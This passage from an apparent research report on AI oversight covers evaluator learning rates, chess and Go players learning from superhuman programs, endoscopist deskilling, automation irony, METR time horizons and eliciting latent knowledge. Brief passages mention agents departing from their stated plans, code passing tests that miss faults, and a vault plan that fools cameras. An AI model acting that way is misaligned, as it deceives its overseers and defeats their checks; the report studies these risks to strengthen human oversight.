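Trattner uses a hypothetical example in which people who practised with AI and people who practised without it are both right 70% of the time at the later test, while people with no further practice are right 60% of the time. Having the AI available adds 20 percentage points. In this example, practising with AI taught people something, but no more than ordinary practice did, and the 20-point benefit lasts only while the AI is available. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". A study with only one of the two comparison groups could show either that practising with AI taught people something or that it taught them no more than ordinary practice, but not both.

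To show that two kinds of practice are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, such as five points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough. They also need to include wrong advice from the assistant if they want to know whether people have learned to catch its mistakes.

Trattner also reports results from a study that used part of this design. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to the answer-first group, the evidence-first group or a group that had sources but no AI during practice. They practised on ten health claims, and 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new claims with evidence about each claim but no AI answer.

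The evidence-first group did no better at this later test than the answer-first group, and may have done worse. Its odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% lower to almost no difference. This result does not support the idea that evaluators learn more if they have to record a verdict before they see the assistant's. It also suggests that the display that helps evaluators work most accurately may not be the one that helps them learn most. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and Jain and colleagues never revealed the AI's verdict to the raters who saw only quotations.

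The result does not settle the question because ten claims are very little practice, the assistant was always right, and the two groups received different amounts of feedback. The study also had no group without further practice, so it could not show whether anyone had learned anything.

The content of an explanation may matter more than when people see it. Trattner cites an experiment on recommending physical exercises. People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with another option made better decisions without help immediately afterwards than people who saw explanations of the AI's choice alone. An assistant for evaluators could similarly explain why a tempting verdict is wrong, but researchers would need a delayed test to see whether the benefit lasts.

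## Experts who work beside stronger machines: skills gained and lost

Chess and Go players have spent years studying with programs that no person can beat. Their records show what skilled people can learn from a stronger machine when they have time and a strong reason to study. Evidence from doctors who use AI during their work suggests that experts can also lose skills when a machine does part of the job.

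### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for ideas that people did not already have, and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

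They started with positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because ideas that the program had learned late in its training were more likely to be new to people. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines from the same search. The network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a small set of weights on those numbers that satisfied this condition at every step:

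weighted total on the preferred line > weighted total on the worse lines

For concepts about preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, and positions that met the same condition were its examples.

Many candidates were ideas that people already knew or that applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know the candidate concept, trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27% of the remainder because it could reconstruct them about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

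The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

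| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first put the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king, which in some continuations lets White give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for only a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

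Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average. This seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. If so, the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than the published figure suggests.

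The experiment had no control group, so it is harder to say what the players learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they may have just started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for them. They had a better comparison for the machine student, because they also trained copies of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those copies improved less. In a similar test with people, some grandmasters would see AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before everyone tried the same new puzzles.

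If learning explains the whole rise from 25% to 47%, the players gained 0.98 in log-odds from four examples per concept, or about 0.25 per example. The average rate in the course records that Koedinger and colleagues analysed was 0.09. But these players already knew an enormous number of chess patterns, and the new concepts mostly combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Someone who had just learned the rules would probably gain little from the same four examples.

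Even these players found some concepts hard to learn. Before the lesson, one grandmaster solved a puzzle about valuing space over material, but then missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same idea. In the earlier version, the researchers suggest that human habits, such as getting the king to safety quickly, may interfere. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

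The results are a proof of concept for having AI teach its overseers, a strategy the Alignment Research Center considered and then argued against. They show that people can probably learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, but they can't show how much, because the team selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program. AlphaZero's moves are also reliably strong, whereas evaluators may have to learn from a system whose honesty is in doubt.

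### Go players after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go games cover far more people and a much longer period. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman Go programs followed in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game.

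They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the best alternative. The quality score was:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

A player whose move reduced the chance of winning from 52% to 49% would score 97%. Average quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so the rise did not come only from stronger players replacing weaker ones.

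Players also started to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points. These gains are small per move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves in a game.

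Professionals could have produced some of this improvement by memorising the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested for this and found that quality rose even among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a sequence that no one had played before. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommended play. Memorising sequences cannot explain all of this, so the professionals had probably learned something they could use in new positions.

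This is some of the best evidence that experts can gain lasting skill from a superhuman system, because professionals normally play without its help. It is weaker evidence about how they learned, since the records do not show how much each player studied with a program and there was no comparable group of professionals without access to one. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made players more willing to try new moves, and whether that made them better.

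Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. A player can try any move, see within seconds how the program rates it, and explore what happens next. The final score shows who won, whether or not the player trusts the program. Evaluators learning to judge legal arguments or medical research have no comparable source of reliable feedback.

### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

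In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an AI system's result without learning the idea behind it. The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem until July 2026. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole, by another polynomial map.

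In a casual social media post on 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that disproves the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, 2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

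Checking the map takes very little mathematics. A person can calculate the determinant, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and find two different inputs with the same output, which means the map cannot be reversible. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that verify the example. Others published checks in the proof-checking language Lean on the day of the announcement. Ramos and colleagues date their check, in another system called Isabelle, to the same day.

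Explaining the map took longer. The mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog the next day. He noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader could therefore be certain that the conjecture was false without knowing how to find such a map.

Part of the counterexample remained unexplained even later. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x²y, where x²y is the monomial and 3 is the coefficient. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties account for the counterexample's monomials, but they describe the choice of coefficients as still an open problem.

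A long proof requires more from its human readers than a single example does. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that on 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the following month. In the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues say that the earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit. A computer check can spare readers from verifying every inference, which in a long proof can take human referees months or years. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant to prove. They can also accept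 a proof without being able to use its methods elsewhere.

These cases support the assumption behind recursive reward modelling that judging a result can be much easier than producing it. When a mechanical check exists, human learning hardly limits oversight, because the check works equally well whether or not its user understands the result. But most of the work evaluators judge has no such check. For example, no program can certify that a drug trial measured the right outcome.

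### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts may get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

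Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI from about three months afterwards.

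| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unassisted detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may concentrate less when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was marking the screen.

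If AI caused the fall, that fall could also have made AI look more useful than it was. A comparison of only the examinations done after AI was introduced would show a 2.9-point advantage for those done with it. But the doctors did no better with AI than they had done alone a few months earlier, and may have done worse. A developer who compares evaluators with and without an assistant could overestimate its benefit in the same way if the unassisted group has already lost skill.

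Although the centres chose at random which days to use AI, this does not help explain the decline, because the doctors working on days without AI had all used it on other days. The decline comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the centres' workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

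Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, which they could presumably change back. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not noticeably change, though they were too rare to compare precisely.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, dispute the word "deskilling". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. That condition matters a great deal for evaluators, whose main job is to notice when AI is wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their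 study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

### Later studies of endoscopists

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether any change lasts after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory tests.

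| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but had no clear effect on the skill they retained. In the last phase, without AI, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.34), after adjusting for differences between doctors. This estimate may still be slightly too high because it does not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. The group's unadjusted average was higher than at the start, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The experienced doctors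 showed no clear change in any phase.

The trial does not rule out a loss among experienced doctors. The interval for their odds in the last phase runs from 0.76 to 1.12 times the starting level. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unassisted detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors might become less attentive while they expect help and recover once they know it has gone. Even a temporary effect would matter for an evaluator who works with an assistant most of the time, because it would last as long as the regular use did.

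Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". But doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

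### What before-and-after records show about cause

Any comparison of experts before and after they get access to AI has to estimate what would have happened without it:

effect of AI = observed change − change that would have happened anyway

Go results were nearly flat for 66 years, so it is reasonable to set the last term close to zero. The improvement began when superhuman programs arrived, and no other event in the records explains it as well. In Poland, the comparison period was only three months, and the number of examinations rose by about three-quarters just as the doctors started using AI. The evidence that AI caused the change is therefore much stronger for the gains in Go than for the losses in colonoscopy.

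A randomised trial could estimate the last term better. Researchers would measure every doctor's unassisted detection, randomly choose which doctors start using AI, and then compare both groups on examinations without it. They would need to test the doctors during the months when they regularly use AI and again after they stop, since the timing of the tests may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

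The two professions also used AI differently. Go players studied with it between games and made their own decisions when they played, while endoscopists used it to point out growths as they worked. This matches the laboratory evidence that people learn less when AI does the part of a task they need to practise. But games and medicine differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the way people used AI caused the different outcomes.

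### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general version of this problem in 1983. An operator who controls a process by hand gets constant practice and knows what state it is in. Once a machine handles the routine work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the state of the process, but still has to take over when the machine fails, often in the hardest cases. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation because better machines can leave people less prepared to take over.

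*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. An agent may produce plans, tool commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Users often have to approve individual actions while trying to get the job done, and after many harmless requests they may approve the next one without much thought. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

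These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests miss the fault, which are among the cases the human is supposed to catch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. An approval button gives a person control but does not help them recognise when to intervene.

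*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, short experiments and users' own reports. It does not measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose skill, or whether they lose skills they learned long before. Its argument also applies less to people who keep doing the task themselves, as Go professionals do.

Mitchell and colleagues add that evaluators who lose skill may also make the next model harder to supervise, because developers train models on people's judgements. Bainbridge's factory operators did not face this danger.

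## How much an evaluator can gain in a day, a month and a year

A developer could try to offset any loss of skill by paying evaluators to train. Nobody has trained evaluators for a year and measured their unaided accuracy along the way, so any estimate of their gains has to combine evidence about other learners. The estimates here are rough calculations from stated assumptions, not published findings. They apply to full-time training in material that experts already understand, because trainees need correct answers to learn from.

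### From effect size to speed-up

Converting a tutoring effect into a speed of learning requires knowing how much ordinary teaching achieves. If ordinary teaching raises scores by *g* standard deviations, tutoring adds *d*, and people learn at a steady rate, then:

speed-up = (g + d) ÷ g

Suppose an ordinary 16-week course raises scores by 1 SD. If tutoring adds another 0.3 SD, close to the result of the trial in 19 universities, trainees would learn 1.3 times as fast and reach the same level in about 12 weeks. If it adds 0.7 SD, close to the median for older computer tutors, they would learn 1.7 times as fast and need nine to ten weeks.

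| Gain from ordinary teaching (*g*) | Speed-up if *d* = 0.1 | Speed-up if *d* = 0.3 | Speed-up if *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 1 SD | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 2 SD | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 4 SD | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

The same tutor saves much less time in a course that already teaches a lot. Trials rarely report *g*, but it can be estimated from the practice records. Lee and colleagues report a gap of 0.83 log-odds between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of starting knowledge. If starting knowledge is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.62 log-odds. At the average learning rate of 0.09 log-odds per attempt, practising every component seven times raises a typical learner by 0.63 log-odds, or about 1 SD.

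This value could be too high or too low. It leaves out what students learned from lectures before they started to practise, and including that would make *g* larger. The model also pulls its estimates for students with few answers towards the average, so the true spread in starting knowledge is probably wider than estimated, which would make *g* smaller. On the same scale, a tutoring effect of 0.3 SD equals about two extra attempts at each component, and 0.7 SD equals about five.

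The formula also shows that tutoring is far from solving the problem of slow learning. If *g* is 1 SD, a tutor would need an effect of 9 SD to make people learn ten times as fast, but the largest effect in Kulik and Fletcher's review of computer tutors was 3.18 SD.

### Hours of practice in a bounded field

Counting practice attempts gives a separate estimate. The Digital Tutor's designers counted about 500 core ideas in their curriculum, and learners in the practice records typically needed about seven attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a component. If each attempt takes four minutes, which is an assumption, the total is:

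500 components × 7 attempts × 4 minutes = 14,000 minutes, or about 233 hours

That is just under six 40-hour weeks, but it is a lower bound. The 233 hours don't include the first explanation of each idea, because the students studied by Koedinger and colleagues had already had lectures and readings when they started at 65% correct. They also don't include relearning what is forgotten, or learning to combine ideas in one judgement. Two review attempts at each component some weeks later would add 67 hours.

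The Digital Tutor course took 640 hours, with about 58 minutes on the tutor for each core idea. Seven four-minute attempts would take 28 of those minutes and leave 30 for explanation, review and longer problems, so the two estimates are compatible. But both take the figure of 500 from the Digital Tutor, which means that comparing them only checks the time per idea.

Changing the assumptions one or two at a time shows which of them matter most.

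| Change to the calculation | Hours | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 233 | 6 |
| Trainees start at 75% correct and need 4 attempts | 133 | 3 |
| Trainees start at 55% correct and need 13 attempts | 433 | 11 |
| Each attempt takes 10 minutes | 583 | 15 |
| Trainees need 95% accuracy, or about 25 attempts | 833 | 21 |
| The field has 2,000 components | 933 | 23 |
| 95% accuracy and 10 minutes per attempt | 2,083 | 52 |

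The time per attempt is the least certain input. A student can finish a step of algebra in seconds, but checking how a trial handled its missing patients could take half an hour. The required accuracy matters about as much. If a developer wants evaluators to be right 95% of the time on each component, and each problem takes ten minutes, it should plan for a year of practice instead of six weeks.

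AI-written exercises would not shorten the practice much. Users of Campus AI in the study by Beauchesne and colleagues needed a median of 7.22 attempts, which would make the total 241 hours. Their slower average rate matters more at a higher standard, because going from 65% to 95% accuracy at 0.066 log-odds per attempt takes about 35 attempts, or 1,167 hours for the whole field. This may be an underestimate, since these users' observed accuracy rose only from about 73% to 85% over 18 attempts.

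AI could save more time in preparing the course, which took years for the Digital Tutor. College instructors rated 88% of a sample of Campus AI's components as at least somewhat clear, and experienced teachers rated 86.5% of a sample of exercises as good and 2.2% as factually incorrect. At that rate, a trainee who made all 3,500 attempts on different exercises would see about 77 with factual mistakes. A specialist would probably notice many of these mistakes, but a newcomer to the field could easily learn them.

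How much people are willing to practise also limits what they can gain. After Beauchesne and colleagues removed components with fewer than five attempts, the median user had practised only three components. Paid evaluators would do more, but developers should not expect them to cover 500 components in their spare time.

### How much an evaluator can read

Reading speed limits how much work an evaluator can inspect personally. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. People who read English as a second language were slower. Brysbaert also cites a review that found speeds above 1,000 words per minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding, so speed-reading lessons would not help much.

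At the average reading speed, an evaluator would read about 86,000 words in six hours. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. If it has 3,000 pages of 400 words, reading it once would take 84 hours, or 14 six-hour days. The evaluator would also need time to compare clauses and look up the law.

People may read more slowly when they are trying to learn. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that they read about 200 words per minute when they expect a test and 138 when they are memorising. Brysbaert found no evidence for such fixed speeds, except that people read a text and scan it for particular words at different speeds. Carver's figures are still useful as cautious assumptions for difficult material. An evaluator who reads for three hours a day, 200 days a year, could finish about 1,070 research papers of 8,000 words at the average speed, 900 at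 200 words per minute and 620 at 138.

Reading speed is unlikely to be the main constraint during training. A trainee who learned six ideas a day, roughly the Digital Tutor's pace, and spent three hours a day reading could read more than 7,000 words about each idea. Most explanations are much shorter. Reading speed becomes a constraint when the evaluator has to check a long piece of work.

### Estimates for three levels of expertise

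The estimates below assume six hours of training a day, 120 hours a month and 1,200 hours a year. They cover three goals, each with its own measure of progress.

The first goal is one narrow judgement, such as finding selective dropout in a clinical trial. Suppose this judgement has four components, each taking 30 minutes to explain, and the evaluator succeeds only by getting all four right on a new case without help. This is stricter than measuring the share of correct verdicts, because someone who guesses whether an analysis is sound will be right about half the time.

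The second goal is to learn a bounded technical field of 500 ideas, measured by how many ideas the trainee has learned to 80% accuracy. The third is to reach research-level expertise, measured against Ericsson's estimate of 10,000 hours of deliberate practice.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy on each component of the narrow judgement | 55% | 65% | 75% | 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile in the practice records |
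| Time per attempt | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Assumed |
| Time per idea in the bounded field | 160 minutes | 60 minutes | 28 minutes | Low: 13 attempts of 10 minutes plus 30 minutes of explanation. Middle: the Digital Tutor. High: practice alone |
| Hours to research-level expertise | 10,000 | 7,700 | 5,900 | Ericsson's figure, divided by speed-ups of 1, 1.3 and 1.7 |

An evaluator learning the narrow judgement spends two hours of the first day on explanation, which leaves four hours for practice. In the middle case, that is enough for 15 attempts at each of the four components. At a gain of 0.09 log-odds per attempt, accuracy on each component rises from 65% to 88%, and the chance of getting all four right rises from 18% to 60%. The monthly estimate adds ten attempts per component, spread over several weeks. The yearly estimates are guesses, because the practice records do not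 follow one skill for that long and gains usually shrink over time.

| Goal and measure | Training | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow judgement:** chance of getting all four components right | None beyond an explanation | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| | A day | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| | A month, with spaced practice | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| | A year, with regular review | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| **Bounded field:** ideas learned, out of 500 | A day | 2 | 6 | 13 |
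| | A month | 45 | 120 | 257 |
| | A year | 450 | All, after about four months | All, after about two months |
| **Research-level expertise:** share of the required practice | A day | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| | A month | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2% |
| | A year | 12% | 16% | 20% |

In a day, an evaluator can therefore make a useful gain on one well-defined judgement, but can cover only about 1% of a bounded field. In a month, they can cover about a quarter of the field in the middle case. In a year, they can cover most or all of it, but complete less than a fifth of the practice that research-level expertise usually takes. At 1,200 hours a year, the full 10,000 hours would take more than eight years, or about five with a tutor that has the larger effect.

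The columns show results under different assumptions and are not confidence intervals. None of the field estimates subtracts what people forget. Someone who has learned 500 ideas to 80% accuracy will fail many problems that need several of them at once.

The figures for research-level expertise are the roughest. A person with 16% of the practice would not necessarily catch 16% of the errors an expert would, because early practice usually brings larger gains and catching some errors may require knowledge that comes only late. Ericsson's figure also describes people aiming for the highest level in fields such as music. An evaluator with a doctorate in a neighbouring field may already know many of the components and could need far fewer hours. An evaluator who trains for only one hour a day alongside ordinary work would need 500 working days, or two and a half years, to learn the bounded field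 at the middle rate.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The practice records and the Digital Tutor results both indicate that learning a technical field with about 500 ideas to 80% accuracy takes hundreds of hours. The tutoring trials are consistent with this, since most of them involved far fewer hours of teaching and their gains were about what a few extra practice attempts per component would produce.

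Dividing the 233 hours by the tutoring speed-up would double-count some of the benefit of a tutor, because the seven attempts already include it. Only a tutor that taught better than the software in the practice records would reduce the total further.

The Digital Tutor was at least 2.2 times as fast as the 35-week classroom course, whereas the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times for typical tutors. Dividing the technicians' 9.6 years of service by the Digital Tutor's 16 weeks makes the gap look much larger, because it gives a speed-up of 31 times. But the technicians had spent those years working, not studying, so the classroom course is a better comparison.

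For developers, whether evaluators study or only work matters more than which tutor they use. Replacing routine rating with well-designed practice could save years, while a modest improvement to an already good course may save weeks.

Experiments with evaluators support this. Neither Bowman and colleagues' participants nor the people who discussed news items with a chatbot showed a clear improvement with practice. Both groups worked on varied problems and had little chance to repeat any one component. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment did become more accurate, though perhaps partly because weaker raters left. A developer who gives evaluators only an assistant and a year of ordinary work should therefore expect much smaller gains than those in the table.

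Some very short lessons, by contrast, have worked faster than the estimates predict. Beginners learned to sex chicks from photographs within minutes, faster than even the high estimate for a narrow judgement, but they had only one visual difference to learn. A developer might get similar results if an expert can reduce a judgement to one visible sign, but most errors in medicine or law probably have no such sign.

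### Comparison with the pace of AI

A year of training is harder to plan because AI systems improve in the meantime. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

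The time horizon would double in 3.6 months, or about sixteen weeks, which is the length of the Digital Tutor course. It would grow by about 21% in a month and tenfold in a year. In the middle estimate, an evaluator who trains full-time for that year has enough hours to learn two bounded fields and part of a third.

This comparison is loose, first of all because a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as much skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the statistical model behind the measure. In a version that fits METR's data well, the chance of success depends on task length in this way:

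log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

α describes the AI system, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. Each doubling of the horizon raises α, and therefore the system's log-odds on every task, by β. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the log-odds also rise at a steady rate, much as they do in the model of human practice. The two rates are still not comparable, because one is for whole software tasks and the other is for single components of a course.

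Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is not always equally hard. They fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

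The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change would put the current doubling time between about 3.2 and 4 months, still close to the length of the course.

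The choice of period makes a larger difference. In January 2026, METR described the long-run trend as a doubling every six to seven months. At that pace, the horizon would grow by about half during a 16-week course and between three and four times in a year. The faster rate was already visible then, as METR also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months.

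METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Evaluators of medical or legal work can't assume that the systems they judge are improving at the rate measured on software tasks.

Even in AI research, the benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and says they take the timed humans longer than they would take someone already familiar with the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI performance in their own research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the METR-based estimates at 33 times OpenAI's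 internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He converted his METR-based estimates from another capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they suggest that the benchmark overstates how much unaided work AI completes inside these companies.

Evaluators do not have to match the systems they judge. An evaluator might check a 27-hour programming task in an hour if good tests exist. Longer tasks could still be harder to supervise, because METR counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent parts. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. An evaluator would have to follow much of that history to judge the result.

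An evaluator's existing knowledge stays useful as models' time horizons grow. An evaluator who has learned why selective dropout biases a trial can apply the idea to work from a model with twice the horizon. But if that model also writes analyses twice as long, they will take about twice as long to read.

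## Oversight methods that allow for slow human learning

Evaluators who need months to learn one field cannot learn every field AI systems work in. A developer can choose oversight methods that require less learning, or train some evaluators well before it needs them. How much learning evaluators can skip depends partly on whether they have to understand the work they approve.

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiment, says he hopes that any answer people rely on will trace back to a context in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", without deferring much to the model.

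The Alignment Research Center would accept less understanding from the evaluator. In the diamond vault example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an evaluator could ask an AI reporter whether the video shows what is really happening. If an honest reporter answered no, the evaluator could reject the plan without knowing how it fools the cameras.

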